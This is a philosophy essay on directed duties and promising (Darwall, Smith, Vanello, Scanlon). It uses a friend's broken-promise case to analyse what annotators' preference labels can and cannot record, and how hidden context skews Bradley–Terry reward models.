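One could also object that Darwall's theory isn't second-personal enough. If Daniel's authority can't exist without everyone else's, then when he demands the visit, he seems only to be joining a demand his neighbours could also make. Ana might visit his parents because anyone could blame her if she didn't. She would be doing what she owes Daniel, but he would only be the occasion for her duty rather than its source.

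Darwall can reply that depending on something is different from being reducible to it. Daniel couldn't write a cheque without a banking system, but other customers still can't sign his cheques. Only he can release Ana or forgive her. The objector will say that these powers concern a duty that already exists, while the objection is about where the duty came from. When Ana apologises, she has to acknowledge that Daniel had a claim on her before she broke her promise.

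Ana's duty could instead rest on reasons that she and Daniel share with each other but need not share with the whole moral community. This seems natural for friends, but less so for strangers who have little in common, such as two train passengers when one is standing on the other's foot. If it is right about friends, though, an outsider who judges Ana by standards that apply to everyone could reach the correct verdict but miss the reason that binds her.

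Consequentialists object that Darwall makes authority too fundamental. Darwall argues that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason for blame. If Daniel's resentment would make Ana more reliable in future, it might be useful, but that wouldn't show that she had wronged him. Lott (2016), in *Morality, Accountability and the Wrong Kind of Reasons*, replies that this argument fails against indirect consequentialism, the family of views that includes rule consequentialism. According to Lott, Darwall confuses being right to establish a practice with having a right to establish it.

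The practice of promising illustrates the difference. People might be right to establish it because it does so much good, even if nobody had prior authority to impose it. Once the practice existed, Daniel could resent Ana for breaking her promise without calculating what his resentment would achieve. Lott considers two ways of strengthening Darwall's argument and finds neither convincing.

### What an annotator does by choosing "better"

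Darwall and Wallace weren't writing about annotators, so applying their views to preference labels is an inference. On Darwall's theory, an annotator can judge that Ana would wrong Daniel by sending the excuse about a cold, but can't act for Daniel. If the annotator prefers the excuse because they think one missed visit hardly matters, Daniel still hasn't released Ana or given up his complaint.

An annotator therefore has at most representative authority over Ana, the same authority Daniel's neighbours have. Being paid to label replies doesn't add to this authority, although a company might have other grounds for treating annotators as representatives of the public.

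An annotator who clicks "better" probably doesn't exercise even this authority, because clicking doesn't seem to involve addressing a demand to anyone. Ana never sees the label, and she may never send the draft the annotator is judging. Reading the excuse might make the annotator indignant on Daniel's behalf, and on Darwall's account, an annotator who felt this way would implicitly address a demand to Ana. But an annotator can produce the same label without indignation, by applying written guidelines with the detachment of the alien anthropologists.

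The model is not a much better candidate for the addressee. Strawson's account, as Darwall develops it, implies that a demand makes sense only when addressed to someone who can comply because they recognise it as legitimate. Whether or not a language model could ever do this, training methods that use preference labels use them to help determine a numerical adjustment to the model, not to present it with a demand that it could accept or dispute.

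For Darwall, blame without authority is either mere information or mere force, and both descriptions fit a preference label rather well. Developers learn from the label which reply the annotator favoured, and training then pushes the model towards replies of that kind. The label doesn't have to blame anyone to be useful, but its lack of authority makes it a poor substitute for a complaint, even when the annotator sees exactly what is wrong with the excuse.

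A written explanation could come closer to being a demand. An annotator who writes "she shouldn't lie to Daniel, and the assistant shouldn't help her" is telling the developers something about what they should allow, and might well be demanding that they change it.

Calling an option "better" also doesn't mean that anyone is obligated to choose it. Giving the kidney was better than refusing, but refusing wasn't wrong. Similarly, an annotator who prefers the suggestion to ask Daniel might think the excuse would wrong him, or might think it permissible but a little shabby. Darwall's theory suggests asking, more precisely, whether Ana would deserve blame for sending the excuse and whether Daniel could fittingly resent it. An outsider can try to answer these questions, but can't do so just by choosing the better reply.

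## Whether an outsider can know that someone has been wronged

An outsider might misjudge whether Daniel could fittingly resent Ana's excuse. Some people would go further and say that only Ana and Daniel can fully assess whether she wronged him. They might think that outsiders lack facts the parties have, such as exactly what Ana promised, or that a person has to suffer a wrong to understand it. Or they might think that such judgments belong to people who are dealing with one another, so an onlooker who uses the same words is making a different kind of judgment.

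It matters whether they mean that an outsider lacks facts or lacks an experience, because asking questions could provide the facts but not the experience.

### Facts that only the parties have

An annotator who reads only Ana's message may be missing facts that affect what she owes Daniel or how serious it would be to let him down. The two may have a long-standing understanding that either can cancel a favour with a day's notice. He may have told her last week to go only if she had nothing better to do. Or this may be the fourth visit she has tried to get out of.

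Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, describes two friends working out what they owe at a restaurant, one of whom guesses the total without looking at the bill. The other has what Toole calls an epistemic advantage, meaning they are more likely to be right because they have more evidence or reason better with it. Daniel has a similar advantage over the annotator, because he has evidence that the annotator hasn't seen but could fully understand if someone shared it.

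The parties can lack facts too. The annotator has read that Ana would rather go to a concert, but if her excuse works, Daniel will think she is ill and never hear of the concert. She will have wronged him, and the annotator will be in a better position to say so than he is.

Ana and Daniel might also disagree about whether something he said released her. At least one of them would then be mistaken, even though both were there. So although outsiders often know too little to tell whether someone has been wronged, the people involved may not know enough either.

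### What being wronged teaches

Vanello (2025), in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness*, defends a careful version of the view that being wronged teaches something outsiders can't fully learn. One of the main examples is Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University. An eminent scientist there deliberately brushed against her breasts and, after a Christmas party, cornered her in a lift and kissed her against her will. She developed back and neck pains, asked for a transfer, didn't get one and resigned after eight years. When an official asked why she had left, she was too ashamed to describe what had happened and said her reasons were personal, and she lost her claim to unemployment benefits.

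Vanello's argument starts from the philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience, which both teaches people what it is like to go through that kind of thing and changes who they take themselves to be. People make sense of their lives by fitting what happens to them into a personal history, a process Vanello calls autobiographical reflection. Wood had to fit the harassment into her own history, and it hurts to rebuild one's sense of self as someone who has been harassed.

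Vanello holds that inflicting this pain is part of what makes sexual harassment wrong, so someone who has felt the pain understands part of the wrong. Other people can get closer to that understanding by listening and imagining, but they don't fully reach it. Vanello thinks this helps explain why nobody would replace a Holocaust survivor's testimony with a historian's account, however much the historian knew.

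Vanello argues that emotions evaluate what they respond to, in reply to the objection that Wood has learned only about a feeling and not about the wrong that caused it. Someone angry at a remark takes it to be offensive, and typically stops being angry on finding that it wasn't. To explain the anger, that person has to point to what the speaker said. Similarly, women who compared experiences like Wood's had to explain their feelings by pointing to what the men had done. On the account Vanello adopts, people arrive at concepts such as sexual harassment in this way, and others who have never experienced harassment can then learn and use them.

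Not everyone who suffers a wrong gains this understanding. It takes reflection that some people can't manage, and Wood, who didn't have the concept, may not even have been able to say that anyone had wronged her.

### Experts who were never wronged

The philosopher Lidal Dror is more optimistic about what outsiders can know. Dror thinks oppression is wrong mostly because of objective facts about how some people treat others, which anyone can in principle find out. Vanello discusses Dror's example of Jane, a white woman who knows every descriptive and moral fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States but has never experienced it. Dror grants that Jane doesn't know how it feels, but denies that she therefore understands less about how racism works. Dror also worries that if only victims could recognise oppression, everyone else could use ignorance as an excuse.

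Toole also thinks outsiders can come to understand oppression, but puts more weight on how they learn. Oppressed people tend to have more evidence of oppression and develop habits of noticing it. But the most reliable understanding comes from consciousness-raising, in which people meet, compare their experiences and look critically at the patterns. Toole likens this to medical training. A patient who reads about anxiety, a flushed face and a fast heartbeat in a medical file may think of panic attacks, while a doctor infers high blood pressure from the same file. Outsiders can go through consciousness-raising too. Those who haven't may know the term "sexual harassment" and still mistake harassment for harmless flirtation.

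Vanello accepts most of this, agreeing that outsiders can justify their beliefs about a wrong, recognise it in new settings and draw good inferences about it, and that they have no excuse for ignorance. Vanello disputes Dror's separation of how oppression feels from what it is. Dror allows that victims have one advantage, knowing when something hurts. Vanello objects that if the hurt only signals that something is wrong, victims are mere detectors, "like a smoke alarm". If features of what happened can justify the hurt, understanding the hurt involves understanding those features. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, likewise think that the debate has neglected what emotions can reveal about the world.

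Vanello seems right that victims do more than alert others to wrongs, but this doesn't show that outsiders can't tell when someone has wronged another person. In one of Vanello's examples, a bus passenger who has never suffered sexual harassment sees a man rubbing himself against a woman, recognises at once what he is doing and calls it out. Vanello agrees that this passenger sees the wrong. Vanello also doesn't claim that victims are better moral judges overall, since their special understanding is, at least at first, limited to the kind of wrong they have suffered.

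Vanello's argument is hard to use against outsiders for another reason. Suppose Daniel texted Ana to release her from the promise and then forgot he had done so. When she doesn't visit, he might feel betrayed and rethink the whole friendship, exactly as if she had wronged him. He couldn't tell from the pain that she hadn't. He would have to check his phone, and anyone he gave it to could check it too.

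The argument also fits some wrongs much better than others. One broken promise about a Saturday is unlikely to force Daniel to rebuild his sense of self, though a tenth broken promise from the same friend might come closer.

Govier (2013), in *Reflections on the authority of personal experience*, accepts that only a victim knows what her suffering is like, but argues that it is a fallacy to infer that she also has authority over whether the offender is criminally responsible, what sentence he should get or whether he has really repented. Those questions involve law, science and the rights of other people. Govier doubts that even a victim's prerogative to forgive follows from knowing what she suffered. Darwall could agree, since on his theory Daniel's standing to forgive doesn't depend on any special insight into disappointment.

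### Addressing someone and observing them

The remaining reason for excluding outsiders concerns the attitude from which people judge. Behdadi's *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency* develops Strawson's contrast between seeing people as participants in relationships and seeing them as objects to be managed. When you take what Behdadi calls the "you-perspective" on a friend, you see them as someone who can make claims on you. You ask what they would say if you acted a certain way, and how you could justify it to them. From the "it-perspective", you see the friend as an object of concern and ask what would keep them healthy or make them happy.

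Both perspectives are useful, but Behdadi argues that people who take only the it-perspective tend to miss morally relevant facts. One example, from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, is the campaign against slavery in the United States. White abolitionists tended to present enslaved people as objects of pity, and so failed to move the argument beyond cruelty and welfare. Black abolitionists demanded respect as people with claims of their own, which was more effective.

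Behdadi is mainly concerned with those whom people often leave out of moral exchanges, such as infants, animals and people with certain disabilities. Applying the argument to annotators is an inference, but a fairly natural one. An annotator who prefers the excuse only to spare Daniel's feelings is taking the it-perspective. If the annotator asked what Daniel would say on seeing both drafts, they would also consider that he might object to Ana managing his feelings with a lie.

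This doesn't exclude outsiders, because Behdadi holds that imagined address is enough. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks an older relative who displays a racist statue what someone it harms would say if they were in the room. People also make decisions about a baby by imagining how the child will react when older. So a stranger can take the you-perspective on Daniel without meeting him. The danger is that an imagined Daniel will tend to agree with whoever is imagining him. Behdadi recognises that hearing from the actual person has further benefits.

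Daniel's "you wronged me" and an outsider's "she wronged him" are true or false together. If Daniel had released Ana, both speakers would be mistaken, and for the same reason. Only Daniel has the individual authority to complain or forgive, but this doesn't prevent an outsider from knowing the same fact.

### The impartial spectator

Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) describes how an outsider could judge well whether someone has been wronged. Sayre-McCord explains in *Sentiments and Spectators* that Smith thinks people judge whether an act deserves blame by imagining themselves in the place of those it affects and noticing whether they feel resentment. They have to feel the resentment while imagining this, not just predict that they would feel it if the act really happened to them. They can even feel it on behalf of someone killed in a fight, who can no longer feel anything.

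Smith says that an outsider can share a sufferer's resentment only if they also disapprove of the motives of the person who caused the misfortune. If Ana missed the visit because she was driving a neighbour to hospital, Daniel might be angry until he heard why, but an outsider who understood her reasons couldn't share his anger.

Smith counts only the reactions of an "impartial spectator," a real or imagined person who understands the circumstances and has no personal stake in them.

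Such a spectator can correct the wronged person as well as sympathise with them. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Resentment* (2019) quotes Smith's admiration for people who govern their resentment by the indignation an impartial spectator would feel rather than by their own rage. If Daniel wanted to end a ten-year friendship over one Saturday, a spectator could agree that Ana had wronged him and still find his reaction excessive. A spectator can presumably also correct for too little resentment. If Daniel believes the story about the cold, he feels none, but a spectator who knows about the concert can resent the lie for him, much as Smith's spectator does for the dead.

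In *Smith II*, a set of course notes, Darwall (2008) reads Smith as saying that when we share a victim's sense of injury, we don't only sympathise with their pain. We also recognise their authority to resist the wrong or, failing that, to demand compensation or punishment. Smith observes that resentful people chiefly want the offender to realise that they didn't deserve such treatment. So the spectator, while remaining a third party, already sees Daniel as someone with claims, which is what Behdadi asks for.

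A spectator needs to find out a lot about Daniel's circumstances to judge whether he has been wronged. If his father is seriously ill, for example, an invented illness would offend him far more than it would offend most people. A critic might object that the spectator misses such differences by entering Daniel's position as though anyone might occupy it. But his father's illness is a fact about the circumstances, and a well-informed spectator would know it, so the objection doesn't show that only Daniel could make the judgment.

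### Bias on both sides

Smith had good reason to exclude people with a stake. Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990), in *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, collected people's accounts of being angered and of angering someone else. Victims tended to describe the provocation as arbitrary or incomprehensible, and as part of a longer history with lasting harm. Perpetrators tended to describe their behaviour as understandable and the incident as over. The researchers suggest that some quarrels begin when a victim puts up with several provocations and finally responds to all of them, while the perpetrator notices only the last and thinks the victim is overreacting.

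The two kinds of account described different incidents, though, so the study couldn't show who was distorting what. People may have chosen more excusable incidents when writing about their own behaviour. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided this problem by giving participants the same story. Some identified with the victim and some with the perpetrator, and all then retold it in their own words.

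Both groups distorted the story to about the same extent, and significantly more than control participants did. In particular, they left out facts that didn't suit them. Those in the perpetrator's role embellished the mitigating circumstances, while those in the victim's role concentrated on the severity of the offence and played down the perpetrator's kinder actions. The pattern held in all three of the paper's studies, including one in which the researchers told some participants to be as accurate as possible.

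These participants had only imagined being wronged, and the researchers measured how they retold a story, not whom they blamed. *Do You Feel the Same?* (Frisch, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reports three experiments in which 950 people did make moral judgments, after imagining themselves as perpetrator, victim or bystander. In one scenario, a carer leaves a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes to answer the phone. The child is fine in one version and drowns in the other.

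Frisch and colleagues expected the outcome to affect victims' judgments most and perpetrators' least. The first experiment, which used a welding accident and had no bystanders, supported this. Victims in that experiment also judged more harshly overall, averaging 3.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38 for perpetrators. But across the three experiments, the outcome affected moral judgments to a very similar degree whatever role people imagined. The roles had more effect on how people wanted to deal with one another afterwards. So taking a side may distort how people tell a story more than how they judge it, at least when they only imagine being on that side.

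The bystanders' judgments also depended on luck, a tendency Smith had noticed. If a man carelessly throws a stone over a wall into the street and kills someone, people think he deserves punishment, but they would be shocked if he got the same punishment when the stone hit nobody. A spectator with no stake in a case can still be influenced by luck in this way.

Outsiders also have blind spots. Engelstad, in *Should Political Philosophers Attend to Victim Testimony?*, points out that people seldom question arrangements they are used to, and have little incentive to develop concepts for injustices they don't suffer. Listening to victims helps, but not always, because they may adjust what they say to what they think listeners will accept. Engelstad is writing about social injustice, but something similar can happen with a promise between friends. An annotator who regards small lies as good manners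 may think Daniel has no reason to resent Ana's excuse.

### What a judge has and an annotator lacks

Courts regularly decide whether one person has legally wronged another. In a dispute over a broken contract, the judge is a stranger to both sides, and each side has reason to tell the story in its own favour. The judge can read the contract and hear witnesses, and each side can challenge what the other says. The judge can then say who broke the contract and who is owed damages. Judges make mistakes, and no court would hear a case about Ana's Saturday. But people don't usually object that a judge wasn't a party to the contract, and they would object much more strongly to a judge who was.

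An outsider can know that Ana wronged Daniel, and roughly how badly, without knowing from the inside what it is like to suffer that wrong. The claim that only the parties can fully assess a wronging is therefore true only if "fully" includes this inside knowledge. To judge well, the outsider also has to see Daniel as someone with claims, but strangers can do this. Outsiders may still lack relevant facts, which is a practical limit and often a severe one.

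This problem is especially severe for annotators. The control participants in Stillwell and Baumeister's studies had the whole story, while an annotator has only a few lines from Ana, who wants help getting out of a promise. Annotators who work from a fixed transcript can't ask Ana how the promise came about or hear from Daniel, and a judge with only Ana's message would refuse to decide the case.

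A sympathetic spectator would also put themselves in Daniel's position. The question "which reply is better?" doesn't require annotators to do this, but they could do it in perhaps a minute by imagining Daniel reading the two drafts. They might then see what is wrong with the excuse, but they wouldn't learn whether Daniel had already told Ana that she needn't go.

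## Promises, release and what a ranking of two replies records

Few things an annotator could learn about the case matter more than whether Daniel has told Ana that she needn't go. He can release her from her promise by saying so, but a neighbour, the assistant or Ana herself can't.

### Binding and releasing

Ana exercised a normative power when she made her promise, and Daniel exercises one when he releases her from it. Faggion (2026), in *Who believes in robust normative powers?*, explains that people exercise such a power by communicating an intention to change, through that very communication, what someone must or may do. A promise obligates the speaker, an order obligates someone else, and consent gives someone else permission. A request gives the hearer a reason to act but no obligation.

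Such acts usually need a second person. According to Faggion, theorists commonly accept that a promise takes effect only if the other person receives it. So Ana can't bind herself to Daniel by muttering a promise he doesn't hear, and it seems Daniel can't release her by privately deciding that he doesn't care. Ana can't release herself either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes's argument that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself isn't bound at all. Some philosophers defend promises to oneself against this argument. But if Ana could cancel her promise to Daniel whenever she liked, it's hard to see what the promise would give him.

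A promise also gives Daniel more than information about what Ana will do. Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, imagines someone who will enjoy a party only if an acquaintance stays away. The acquaintance would love to come, but says her doctor has told her that a vaccine will keep her in bed for two days. This assurance may be firmer than any statement of her intentions. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, she is free to go, though perhaps she should warn the other guest. If she had instead assured the guest by saying that she intended to stay away, she might be obliged to do so. Owens concludes that promising can't exist just to supply information. People often want the right to decide what someone else does, and a promise gives them that right.

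If Ana had told Daniel only that she would probably look in on his parents, a friendly warning on Friday would be enough. But she promised, and a warning doesn't release her from a promise. If she wrote "I'm so sorry, but I've decided to go to a concert on Saturday", she would be honest and polite, but she would be announcing a decision that is Daniel's to make. An annotator who reads mainly for tone could easily rate that message as highly as one in which she asks him to release her.

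Faggion adds that an exercise of a normative power may be valid only if it meets certain conditions, such as freedom from coercion and sufficient information. This makes the excuse about a cold look worse. Daniel would probably answer "don't worry, get well soon", which sounds like a release. But he would be excusing Ana because of an illness she doesn't have, so the release is arguably invalid and she still owes him the visit. If he hears about the concert and tells her to enjoy it, he does release her.

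### Why a few words can change a duty

David Hume found promises mysterious and compared them to transubstantiation, because a form of words seems to create an obligation out of nothing. Raz answered that promises bind because it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves and give rights to others. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise, We'll Grant you All*, objects that a power can be desirable without existing. If a university's rules allow a dean to suspend students for protesting in the library, the dean has that power even if a committee would use it better. Murphy thinks Raz gives no argument for treating morality differently, as if any rule a sensible legislator would enact were already in force.

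Murphy sides with Hume, who held that promises bind because the social practice of promising is valuable. This view has the weakness that Melden and Scanlon saw in Rawls's account of promising. Murphy acknowledges that, on this view, Ana does not owe the visit to Daniel in particular.

On Scanlon's account, roughly, if Ana deliberately leads Daniel to expect her visit, knowing that he wants to be assured of it, she must go unless he agrees that she need not. This account relies on neither a special power nor a practice. Faggion doubts that moral philosophy can settle the dispute, because it depends on whether one accepts rights and obligations as basic or insists on deriving them from other human interests.

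An annotator doesn't have to choose between these accounts either, at least in ordinary cases. If Daniel wanted Ana's assurance, they all imply that she should find out whether he will release her. Scanlon's principle explicitly mentions the other person's consent, and Murphy can treat release as a move that the practice of promising allows, much as the university's rules allow the dean to suspend someone. The accounts differ on whether Ana is still bound if she discovers that Daniel never wanted her assurance. Scanlon holds that a mother who promised her daughter a sewing machine is free once she learns that her daughter doesn't want it, even if the daughter never releases her, but defenders of normative powers find that answer plainly wrong.

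### A release that the prompt leaves out

Suppose a company collects labels on 1,000 conversations like Ana's, and in 300 of them the friend has already released the person who made the promise. Annotators can see the release in the earlier messages, but the company stores only the last message, which never mentions it, so the reward model receives the same prompt every time. The annotators compare "ask Daniel first" with "go and enjoy the concert". When there has been no release, 90% of them prefer "ask Daniel first". After a release, only 20% do, perhaps because they think it kinder to check again.

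The share of all labels that favour asking is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the scores of two replies is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers the first. The pooled labels therefore give a gap of ln(0.69/0.31), or about 0.80, in favour of asking. The gap should be ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20, for conversations without a release, and ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.39, for conversations with a release, where "go and enjoy the concert" should score higher.

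So 0.80 is too small for 700 of the conversations and has the wrong sign for the other 300. It also differs from the average of the two correct gaps, which is about 1.12. Collecting a million more labels of this kind wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of 0.80 more precise.

The damage in this example is modest, because a model trained on these scores will tend to tell everyone to ask first, and people whose friends have already released them will send an unnecessary text. But if friends had released 70% of the people instead of 30%, the pooled share would be 0.41 and the gap about −0.36. Training would then push the model towards telling everyone to enjoy the concert, including the 300 people who still owed their friends a visit. The favoured reply changes when releases pass about 57%. Whether the assistant helps Ana to wrong Daniel would therefore depend on how often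 other people's friends release them from their promises.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this problem hidden context, meaning any information that affects annotators' judgments but doesn't reach the reward model. It can be a fact about the case, as here, or the annotator's identity, their criterion or a lapse of attention. The main example is an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most of the customers who rate it have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The company therefore trains the assistant to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college.

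Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that annotators prefer it to the alternatives, so each choice counts the same however much is at stake. In the version where 70% of friends have granted a release, advising everyone to text and ask would waste a minute for the people already released, while advising everyone to go to the concert would lead the other 30% to break a promise. Someone weighing these harms might well advise everyone to ask, but the Borda count ignores the size of the harms and favours the concert. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the average value of each reply from such comparisons, so replacing the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't solve the problem in general.

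### Detecting the missing fact, and supplying it

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed training a model that gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. A wide range suggests that something missing from the model's input is affecting the labels. They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's input didn't include which criterion applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the visible text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the researchers trained on the helpfulness labels alone, 77% for the harmlessness labels alone, and only 53% for the two together. So the method detected that the combined data mixed two kinds of judgment.

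They also scored each reply by the bottom of its range, as a cautious person might. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, each with one safe reply and one harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 13.4% for the best of the cautious models, which was only slightly less accurate in judging helpfulness. In Ana's case, such caution might favour asking Daniel even when most friends had granted a release.

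A wide range could equally come from annotators who disagree about how seriously to take a promise to visit someone's parents, so it wouldn't show that the missing fact was a release. With only one pair of replies, a wide range couldn't be detected at all, because a pooled share of 69% could also come from annotators who all leaned slightly towards asking.

Later methods try to model the different contexts separately. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, one for each group of annotators, and uses the prompt to decide how much weight each receives. *AllotNet* (2026), which concerns judgments about distributing humanitarian aid, has several sets of weights and a gate that selects among them using recorded background variables. These methods preserve disagreements that a single score would average away. But they need information that distinguishes one context from another, and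 the stored version of Ana's message contains none. At best, either method could treat every such message as 70% likely to come from someone whose friend hasn't released them.

The direct remedy is to give the reward model the missing facts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scores a reply using both the user's question and stored information about the user. The researchers asked 87 people to judge pairs of replies to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. One reply in each pair drew on the person's own stored memories and the other didn't. A model trained on these judgments predicted people's clear preferences correctly 72.8% of the time. A language model used as a judge without this training scored 59.6%, and existing reward models averaged 58.8%, even though both were given the memories too. The facts alone were evidently not enough, and the trained model also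 had the judgments of people who knew how those facts bore on their own questions. For Ana, the stored memories would have to include whatever Daniel said to her.

If nobody can supply the fact, the assistant could ask Ana for it: "Has Daniel already told you that you needn't go? If not, check with him first." That is probably the best reply given only her message. But the informed annotators might mark it down because they already know the answer from Daniel's text. Annotators who saw only what the model sees would be more likely to appreciate the question. So giving annotators extra facts can make the labels worse if the model never receives those facts.

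### The same ranking for two different promises

Even when the prompt contains every relevant fact, a single comparison may not show which of two people is owed the duty. In Roth's example, the visitor could have made the promise to the elderly couple instead of to their son. The visit would be the same, but the visitor would owe it to the couple.

Ana's message can therefore also have two versions. In one she writes "I promised Daniel I'd visit his parents on Saturday", and in the other "I promised Daniel's parents I'd visit them on Saturday". The rest of the message, about the concert, is the same. In both cases the assistant offers the replies "keep the visit" and "skip it and go to the concert". Most annotators would surely prefer "keep the visit" in both versions. If 90% do, the score gap is about 2.20 in both.

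The labels are the same in both versions, but Ana owes the duty to Daniel in one and to his parents in the other. Only those she promised can release her, and she owes them an apology for breaking the promise if she goes to the concert without asking anyone.

Unlike in the problem of the hidden release, the single comparison here yields good advice. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) explains why, building on the Borda count theorem. It shows that when people rank a pair the same way in every hidden context, a single reward model with unlimited data ranks the pair that way too. So even if Ana's message didn't mention whom she had promised, the model would still learn to favour keeping the visit. But because annotators give the same answer in both versions, their answer contains no information about which version they were judging.

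Ranking two replies also doesn't show what an annotator would think of other replies. Buyl and colleagues make the general point that choosing one reply over another gives little guidance on how to judge alternative phrasings. An annotator who chose "keep the visit" may have no idea whom Ana should ask if she wants to get out of it, or may have a firm view but no chance to express it in the comparison.

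### What a set of comparisons can reveal

The best response to this example is to collect more comparisons. Suppose the assistant also offers the replies "ask Daniel whether he'd mind" and "ask his parents whether they'd mind". If annotators understand promises, perhaps 85% will prefer asking Daniel when she promised Daniel, and 15% when she promised his parents. The score for asking Daniel minus the score for asking his parents is then about 1.73 in the first case and −1.73 in the second.

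The individual authority that Darwall describes suggests further comparisons. The table gives the choices that a careful annotator would probably make.

| Replies to compare | Ana promised Daniel | Ana promised his parents |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the visit, or skip it | Keep it | Keep it |
| Ask Daniel, or ask his parents | Ask Daniel | Ask his parents |
| After Daniel says "go to the concert": go, or check with his parents | Go | Check with his parents |
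| After Ana misses the visit: admit the broken promise to Daniel, or to his parents | To Daniel | To his parents |

The top row is the same for both promises, and the other three rows change when the recipient does. Annotators who considered only who benefits couldn't produce this pattern, because Daniel's parents benefit from the visit in both versions, so those annotators would have Ana ask the parents every time. Annotators who cared only about honesty wouldn't produce it either, since Ana can be equally honest with Daniel and with his parents.

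Identifying the person to whom a duty is owed takes several comparisons because no single one is decisive. In Gilbert's example, Jane makes a promise to Diana, but Timmy can excuse her from it. Someone who looked only at labels about whom Jane should ask to excuse her might conclude that she owed the duty to Timmy. Labels about whom she should apologise to if she failed to turn up without asking would point to Diana.

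A set of labels can therefore reveal a duty's direction even though a single label doesn't. On the will account, direction consists in the power to waive the duty, so labels that track that power track direction itself. If the antecedence objection is right, those labels are only evidence of direction. The labels also can't refute a rule consequentialist, who would fill in the table in the same way.

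### What the labels depend on

The argument assumes that the prompt states whom Ana promised. Suppose she writes only "I said I'd visit Daniel's parents", and that half of the people who write this promised Daniel and half promised his parents. Annotators who know the facts will prefer asking Daniel 85% of the time when the promise was made to him and 15% of the time when it was made to his parents. The pooled share is 50%, so the score gap is zero. Annotators who thought it made no difference whom she asked would produce the same result.

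More pairwise comparisons may not resolve this. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies a standard model in which the values people place on different options follow a joint normal distribution. It proves that pairwise comparisons can't show which preferences tend to go together, however many pairs people judge. Researchers can learn this by asking people to pick the best of three options instead.

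In a simplified example, the assistant offers three replies: ask Daniel, phone his mother, or phone his father. Half of the annotators know that Ana promised Daniel and always choose to ask him. The other half know that she promised his parents and always choose a parent, with no preference between the two. The annotators then split 50–50 on every pair of replies, just as they would if they were all indifferent. But when they pick the best of all three, 50% choose Daniel and 25% choose each parent, whereas indifferent annotators would choose each reply a third of the time. From this difference, developers could infer that the same message came from two kinds of case, but not which kind Ana's was.

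Developers also have to ask for the right comparisons. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats labelling as a kind of experiment. Each annotator has a potential answer for every possible pair of replies, but developers observe only the answers for the pairs they show. If both of the assistant's replies to Ana suggest talking to Daniel, developers don't learn what the annotator thinks of asking his parents, and the reward model has to extrapolate from other prompts. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends choosing questions strategically to learn a user's preferences quickly. Developers could do the same here. They would learn more from a few pairs in which one reply suggests talking to Daniel and the other suggests asking his parents than from thousands about whether to keep the visit.

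Finally, the annotators have to know who is owed the duty, because their labels record only what they believe about its direction. Some will think it considerate to ring Daniel's parents, regardless of who received the promise, because the parents are expecting a guest. If most annotators think so, a model trained on their labels will tend to send Ana to the wrong people.

Even annotators with sound beliefs won't be perfectly consistent, and the rates of 90% and 85% in these examples are probably too high. In the study behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged some pairs of replies to their own questions again after three days, and they preferred the same reply in only 51 of 75 comparisons. Developers would need many labels on each comparison to tell a difference between the two promises from noise.

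### Whether good advice needs any of this

A developer could accept all of this and still doubt that it matters. People want the assistant to give Ana good advice, and it can do that without any record of whom she owes. Labels on "keep the visit" already train it toward such advice. The underlying language model was also trained on a great deal of text about promises before any preference labels were used, so it may well suggest asking Daniel without further training. And if it tends to recommend talking to everyone involved, it will usually include the right person.

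Much of this is true. An assistant can treat Daniel properly without a label that names him, just as Ana can without a theory of directed duties. Most promises benefit the person they were made to, so even a crude habit of consulting whoever benefits would give the right answer in those cases.

The habit fails in cases like Ana's. Suppose Daniel's parents ring her and say that they would be just as happy to see her another weekend. If she made the promise to them, she can now go to the concert. If she made it to Daniel, she can tell him what they said, but she still has to ask him to release her. An assistant that had learned only to keep the people affected happy would tell her to go in both cases. Recommending that she talk to everyone isn't safe either. In Roth's version, the visit is a surprise, and a call to the parents would spoil it. Once Daniel has released her, insisting that she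 consult his parents would give them a veto over a promise she didn't make to them.

In such cases, good advice to someone who promised Daniel differs from good advice to someone who promised his parents. A model can't give both unless its training made it sensitive to the difference. Ordinary training text, labels on the right comparisons or both could do this. A developer who believes ordinary text is enough can check by changing only the recipient of the promise in Ana's message and seeing whether the advice changes. The comparison between keeping the visit and skipping it wouldn't test this, because a model insensitive to the difference would still get it right.

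## Apologies and forgiveness judged by recipients and by onlookers

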